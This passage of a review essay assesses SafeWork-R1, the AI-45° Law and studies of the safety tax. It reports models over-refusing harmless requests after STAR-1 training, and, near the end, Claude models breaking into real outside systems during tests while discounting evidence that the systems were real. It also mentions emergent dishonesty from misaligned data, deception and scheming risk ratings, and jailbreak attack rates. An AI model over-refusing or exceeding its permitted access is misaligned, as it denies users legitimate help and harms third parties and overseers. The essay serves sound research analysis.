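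The verifier gave SafeWork-R1 a lower score, 77.1, on the 1,000 internal safety prompts that the laboratory used to test guidance from the value models. The model answered without that guidance, so the score suggests that its training left considerable room for improvement on prompts outside the public benchmarks.

The search results are more convincing because they involve questions with known answers. On four benchmarks, two of them using live internet search, the share of answers that were wrong but stated with certainty fell from 43% for the base model to 8%. A model could achieve this by calling everything uncertain, so it helps to work out how often its certainty was justified. Accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, and reliability (right and certain, or wrong and uncertain) rose from 56% to 75%. Together these figures imply the following:

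| Share of all answers | Base model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | 25% | 26% |
| Right but uncertain | 1% | 17% |
| Wrong but certain | 43% | 8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 31% | 49% |

When the base model was certain, it was right 37% of the time, compared with 76% for SafeWork-R1. SafeWork-R1's certainty is therefore a much better guide to whether to trust an answer, but the model was also unsure about two-fifths of its correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter sister model had a wrong-but-certain rate of only 2%, but by the same calculation it was uncertain about roughly nine answers in ten.

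The laboratory recruited 243 people for a user study and kept valid data from 237. Each participant talked to five models in random order, for at least five turns each, about a case drawn from SIUO or M³oralBench, and then filled in a questionnaire. The random order and the real conversations are strengths of the study. The laboratory concludes that SafeWork-R1 performed about as well as the leading models.

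Some of the report's more specific conclusions go beyond the evidence. It infers that SafeWork-R1 reasons as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 because the differences were not statistically significant, but a study with too few participants or a crude measure can miss a real difference. It also reports that SafeWork-R1 never deceived users while other models sometimes did. It does not explain how it identified deception, and the text-analysis tools it names measure the style and social content of language, which is not enough to tell whether a statement is true. SafeWork-R1's faster responses, under one second compared with at least three, may be due more to the servers than to the model.

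### The sister models

The three sister models show that the result does not depend on one base model.

The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 30.8 to 84.2 on SIUO and from 32.4 to 65.1 on FLAMES. It also improved on four of the five general benchmarks and was unchanged on the fifth. The InternVL3 version had similar safety gains, but its general ability improved less, by about 4 points on average, and its XSTest-Safe score fell from 100 to 98.8.

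The DeepSeek version skipped supervised fine-tuning, the stage where SafeLadder uses reasoning from stronger models, so its gains cannot come from that reasoning. Its rate of harmful responses on the StrongReject benchmark fell from 62.0% to 0.2%. It also gained 7 to 9 points on a mathematics contest, a coding test and a mixed benchmark, and lost about 1 point on each of two others. Reinforcement learning with both general and safety rewards was evidently enough to raise most scores for both safety and capability. The laboratory gives no IFEval results for any of the sister models, so it is unclear whether they also became worse at following instructions.

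Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The 7-billion-parameter model's MSSBench score rises from 51.7 to 65.1, a gain of 13.4 points, but the laboratory lists it as 23.4. In the single-turn attacks, the base model's average is listed as 79.4%, although its two component scores are both about 76%. The averages on the value benchmarks do not match the individual scores for any of the four commercial models. Correcting these numbers would not change the overall picture, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

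### Safety "aha moments"

The laboratory argues that SafeWork-R1 has an "intrinsic safety mindset" and sometimes safety "aha moments", or sudden insights into a danger. In one example, a user submits a photo of someone doing a trick in a city and asks how to improve balance while snowboarding. The model's chain of thought mentions the urban setting, and its answer gives ordinary advice and ends with a warning to check that the area is safe and legal.

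To look for such moments inside a model, the laboratory measured mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here X is the model's internal state at one point in its reasoning, Y is a safe reference answer, and H is uncertainty. If the internal state contains no information about the safe answer, the mutual information is zero. To get the reference answers, the laboratory had GPT-4o answer a set of safety-related questions and kept the answers that the laboratory's safety verifier approved. It then measured the mutual information at each step of the reasoning of the model being tested.

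The values jumped at certain words, often ones such as "remember", "avoid" and "legal". The detailed word counts come from 7-billion-parameter models. Safety-related words appeared at these peaks more often after training for safety and efficiency. Training for efficiency also reduced the number of words like "however" and "but".

This shows that information related to a safe answer is concentrated at particular points, and that training changed which words appear there. On Pearl's ladder of causation, the finding is an association, so it does not show that the peaks cause the model to answer safely. An intervention would test that by suppressing the internal state at a peak and checking whether the answer becomes less safe.

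Similar wording could also explain some of the pattern more simply. Safe answers from GPT-4o are likely to contain words such as "avoid" and "remember", so a model about to write similar advice would share information with them whether or not it had detected a danger. Repeating the measurement with unsafe reference answers, or with harmless questions, would help separate the effect of wording from the detection of danger. Even then, results from a 7-billion-parameter model might not apply to one ten times larger.

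### Rising together or helping each other

The evidence supports coevolution in the weak sense that safety and general reasoning both improved in four models from three families. The main exception was a loss in instruction following. This is a useful result, given the common worry that safety training reduces capability.

The laboratory goes further and claims "mutual enhancement". It argues that a more capable model understands requests better. It also compared training with and without its method for shortening the chain of thought, and the model trained with the method did better on safety and value benchmarks. Because the laboratory applied the method only to general questions, this result suggests that at least one general skill can carry over to safety.

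The sister models give mixed support to the argument about understanding. The 7-billion-parameter model is much weaker than SafeWork-R1 in general ability, averaging 52 against 69, yet their FLAMES scores are nearly the same, so greater ability seems to have added little there. On SIUO, which requires interpreting an image and text together, the larger model leads by 6 points, as we would expect if the laboratory's argument were right.

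The laboratory has no direct evidence that learning to be safe makes a model more capable. SafeWork-R1 trained on general tasks in both phases of its main reinforcement learning stage, and those tasks could explain the whole gain in general ability. In an online summary of *SafeWork-R1*, Xuhong Wang, one of the project's core leads, makes the more modest claim that safety and competence "need not be a zero-sum game", which requires only that the two can grow together in the weak sense.

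The laboratory published only a run that trained on general tasks, safety and values together, with no comparison run that left out the safety and value rewards. To test whether safety and capability help each other, it could train one copy of the same fine-tuned model on general tasks, a second on safety and values, and a third on both, giving the third as much of each kind of training as the other two received. Safety training would have helped capability if the third copy beat the first on general benchmarks, and capability would have helped safety if it beat the second on safety benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model would be practical for these comparisons because it costs far less to train.

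## Outside evidence and later uses of the law, 2025 to 2026

No outside group appears to have run that comparison or published any test of SafeWork-R1, although anyone can download the weights. Published criticism of the AI-45° Law is also scarce, with the Logogram essay's complaint about the causal ladder being one example. The outside evidence comes from studies of other models and concerns the safety tax.

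### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took three finished reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters and built on the same Qwen model. They fine-tuned each one on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, and compared two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, a short, fixed piece of reasoning comes before a refusal. SafeChain has long chains of thought. For the model they studied most closely, s1.1-32B, the results were:

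| Stage | Reasoning (mean of three tests) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers, which counts against the laboratory's view that more capable models can stay safe more easily. DirectRefusal then removed almost all harmful answers, but left the model reasoning worse than the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and only halved the share of harmful answers. On another of the three models, it lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 8 points and did not reduce harm.

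Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, also fine-tuned finished reasoning models on 1,000 examples, but they selected the examples much more strictly. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer each one by working through a written safety policy. GPT-4o then scored the answers on three criteria. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources. Across five models, safety rose by 40 points on average and reasoning fell by 1.1. The change in reasoning ranged from a loss of 3.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model to a gain of 1.3 for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

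That largest model was also one of the three that Huang and colleagues used, which allows a rough comparison on GPQA. Its score fell 15 points with DirectRefusal and 1 with SafeChain, and rose 5 with STAR-1. The choice of safety data probably explains much of the difference, but Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high, which makes each update change the model more. The 5-point gain is also only ten questions out of 198.

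Keeping the reasoning in safety data short does not seem to be enough to avoid the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a finding that shorter reasoning gives a better trade-off between safety and capability, but the very short reasoning in DirectRefusal did the most damage.

STAR-1 also appears to lower scores more in outside testing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tested it on three models with a partly different set of benchmarks and measured losses of 2.5 to 4.7 points. After STAR-1 training, their 7-billion-parameter model refused 35% of harmless requests, up from 5%, an increase that an average of reasoning scores does not capture.

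### Training on safety and reasoning together

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the remedies tried so far reduced the safety tax but left a slight loss. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues nearly eliminated the tax by using reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning tasks at the same time.

Their method depends on gradients. At each step, the safety tasks and the reasoning tasks each produce a gradient, which determines the direction in which training adjusts the model. For a small step of size η, the reasoning ability lost to the safety update is roughly

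tax ≈ −η × (g_s · g_r)

where g_s is the safety gradient, g_r is the reasoning gradient, and the dot product measures how far they agree. If they conflict, the product is negative and the model pays a tax. If the product is positive, the safety update improves reasoning, which is coevolution in the strong sense.

When the gradients conflict, Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient. For example, if the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), their dot product is −0.6. Removing the component of g_s that opposes g_r leaves (0, 0.8), which keeps most of the safety update and no longer works against reasoning. The guarantee is only approximate, because larger steps have effects the formula leaves out, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

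On models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, average general ability changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, while safety rose by 28 to 52 points. Some individual scores fell, including the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test, which dropped from 39.8 to 33.7. The small average changes suggest that safety and reasoning can coexist, but not that safety training improves reasoning.

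Sun and colleagues also ran part of the comparison that is missing for SafeWork-R1. When they left out the reasoning tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse at mathematics and coding. Its score on a test of whether the reasoning itself recognises danger also fell, from 78.0 to 61.9. Some of that drop is due to losing the gradient correction, since a version with the reasoning tasks but without the correction scored 68.7. The remaining 7 points suggest that practice on general tasks can help safety. The reasoning tasks made little difference on jailbreak tests.

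### Can the results be reconciled?

The studies mostly address different questions. Huang and Wang trained their models on safety alone after reasoning training had finished, so nothing in the new data maintained the models' other skills. SafeWork-R1 and *SAVeR²* kept general tasks in training. Replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning does not by itself prevent a loss of general ability. When Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded only safe responses, their models still lost about 1 to 4 points, somewhat less than with STAR-1.

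The model used as the baseline matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues give scores for three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Version | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, without long reasoning | 44.9 | 80.7 |
| Reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 | 45.4 |
| The same reasoning model after STAR-1 | 57.4 | 93.3 |

Safety training lowered the reasoning score by 3 points compared with the reasoning model. Compared with the Instruct version, however, reasoning was 12.5 points higher and safety 12.6 points higher, almost exactly a 45-degree line. A model can therefore lose reasoning ability to a safety tax and still appear to follow the AI-45° Law if the baseline is a model that had not yet learned to reason at length.

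SafeWork-R1's baseline was an Instruct model, so its gains could hide a tax in the same way. The DeepSeek sister model is better evidence because it was already a reasoning model before SafeLadder and still improved on three of five general tests. But its SafeLadder training also included general tasks, so its gains show only that the whole recipe outweighed any tax.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps safety is also mixed. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Huawei researchers compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. They credit this result to reasoning and self-reflection, but warn that further training, including distillation, may weaken safety. A comparison of released models cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of each developer's safety training. The warning about distillation is relevant to SafeWork-R1, which learned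 its long chains of thought from other models before its safety training began.

### Seven risk areas, three zones

The laboratory's own uses of the law began in July 2025, the same month as SafeWork-R1, with a risk assessment in which Chen and colleagues tested 18 models from Chinese and Western developers. In each risk area, they considered where a model might be deployed, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would make the harm possible. A green rating allows routine deployment with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment.

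| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | Not rated |

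The assessment turned the 2024 paper's red and yellow lines into a procedure that affects deployment, but it did not supply a safety axis that also fits SafeWork-R1. Its persuasion test measures how far a model can shift opinions, which is an ability, so a more persuasive model is less safe almost by definition. SafeWork-R1's benchmarks measure whether a model gives harmful answers. Chen and colleagues report that newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. This fits Zhou's view that safety is lagging, but part of the decline may just reflect growing capability.

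In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues, also at the laboratory, published version 1.5 of the assessment, updating five of the seven areas and testing 13 newer models. The summary table no longer gives zone ratings, so readers cannot use it to see whether models had moved closer to a red line. The update focuses more on remedies. In one small example of improving safety without reducing general ability, a training method lowered models' susceptibility to persuasion by up to 62%. In another experiment, models became dishonest in unrelated areas when just 1 to 5% of their training data was misaligned.

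### "Make Safe AI"

In September 2025, Zhou and four colleagues restated the law in *R²AI*, a position paper whose title stands for "resistant and resilient AI". Resistance is the ability to withstand known threats, and resilience is the ability to recover from new ones and adapt. They contrast "Make AI Safe", which adds safety training and filters after a model is built, with "Make Safe AI", which builds safety in from the start and continues to develop it.

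For SafeWork-R1, "coevolution" meant two scores rising during training. *R²AI* also uses the word to mean that safety keeps adapting to attackers and new environments, much as an immune system adapts to infections. The proposed system has a fast model that responds immediately and a slow one for checking and reflection. A simulated "wind tunnel" attacks the system to find weaknesses, and the fast model gradually learns what the slow one has learned.

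The argument for lasting safety has the same form as a proof by induction. If a system starts safe and every update keeps it safe, it will always be safe. The second condition is hard to meet. If each update had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that a hundred in a row would do so would be about 37%. Zhou and his colleagues accept that some risks will exceed existing safeguards, and they add a "reset-and-recover" mechanism that halts the system and returns it to a verified state. This helps only if someone notices the failure in time and can still undo the damage, and they also warn that a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible.

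*R²AI* also sets out five levels of built-in safety: alignment, intervention, mimetic reflection (imitating behaviour known to be safe), evolutionary reflection (adapting through experience) and verifiable reflection (proving that safety guarantees hold). These differ from the five levels of trustworthiness in the 2024 paper. Slides for *Position* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, show the safety levels beside the three layers of the causal ladder. The first two levels correspond to the first two layers, and the other three divide up the reflectable layer. This makes the top of the ladder more specific, but the levels describe kinds of method and do not provide a scale for scoring models.

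The slides put numbers on the graph, with both axes running from about 0.5 to 0.9 and scores taken from the ranking website aiben.ch. They describe leading models as more capable than safe. This is the closest the laboratory has come to a measure for the law, but the slides give no formula for either score and no reason why 0.7 for safety should be equivalent to 0.7 for capability. On the benchmarks in the SafeWork-R1 report, the base model scored slightly higher for safety than for capability.

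### A rule for accepting updates

By autumn 2026 the laboratory had turned part of *R²AI* into a training procedure. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that attacks a model, tries ways of training it on the successful attacks, and accepts an update only if it passes three checks. The updated model must be safer than the previous version. Its rate of answering harmless requests and its ability to follow instructions must also stay within a small tolerance of the original model's. Because the last two checks always use the original model as the baseline, small losses cannot build up unnoticed over many rounds.

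These checks provide a practical test for too much safety, which the 2024 paper lacked. A model that refuses harmless requests or stops following instructions has gone too far toward safety, whatever units the graph uses. However, the rule does not require safety and capability to improve at the same rate. An update that improves safety and leaves capability unchanged moves a model straight up the graph, not along a 45° line.

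Zheng and colleagues applied the loop to four models. The average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in training, fell from 86% to 31%. Instruction following declined by only 1 to 2 points, whereas SafeWork-R1 lost 11 on a similar test. The checks do not cover scientific reasoning, where Ministral's GPQA score fell from 71.2 to 66.2. The other three models' scores stayed level or improved. The loop stopped after one to three accepted updates, when no further candidate passed, so the results do not yet show that safety can keep improving through a long series of updates.

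The laboratory's newest models improved in both safety and capability, but the capability gain came from a new kind of memory, not from safety training. *Safin-1* (2026) reports that the memory raised average capability by 2.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter version and 2.1 in the 35-billion version, compared with Qwen3.5 models given matched training. A detachable "Safety State", trained while the rest of the model stayed fixed, then reduced successful jailbreaks by 42% and 52% respectively.

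*Safin-1.5* (2026), which explicitly follows the AI-45° Law, adds the update loop and moves hazardous biological and cyber knowledge into parts of the network that the laboratory can delete before public release. Authorised users can get the full version. The laboratory makes the public model safer by removing a capability. On the law's single capability axis, this would count as a loss unless the axis excluded dangerous knowledge.

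### Zhou's statements in 2026

Zhou argued for built-in safety to a policy audience in *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of China's internet regulator. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he said China must stop treating AI safety as an afterthought and criticised companies for building models first and adding guardrails later. He had already rejected this "Make AI Safe" approach in *R²AI*.

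In July 2026, Zhou Bowen offered a new image for development and safety at the conference where he had introduced the law two years earlier. 范 and 江 (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* ("Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory: China shows the responsibility of a major power in global AI governance"), report that he compared them to climbing a mountain rather than to a tug of war. In his comparison, climbers need safe footing at every step, and they should neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety.

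The comparison keeps both halves of the 2024 rule but drops the requirement of equal rates. In a tug of war, as with a safety tax, one side gains only what the other loses. A climber needs safe footing to go higher, so the comparison doesn't have to set a rate at which safety is traded for capability. It also doesn't specify how safe a foothold has to be.

In the same interview, Zhou praised China's official policy of "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展与安全) for its long-term consistency, and contrasted it with shifting positions in the United States and disagreements in Europe. The phrase and the mountain image clearly express a similar idea, but the article does not mention the AI-45° Law or present it as an application of the policy.

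### Replies and actions

SafeWork-R1's safety tests, including those with long conversations, score whether the model wrote something harmful. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can cause harm through its actions even when everything it writes to the user looks acceptable. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the shift from chat to agents as one reason for their February 2026 update of the risk assessment. They found that explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools.

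The serious incidents of 2026 involved actions of this kind. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests and had discounted evidence that they were real. SafeWork-R1's closest equivalent to an agent test was internet search, where the laboratory scored the accuracy and confidence of the answers, not the safety of the model's actions.
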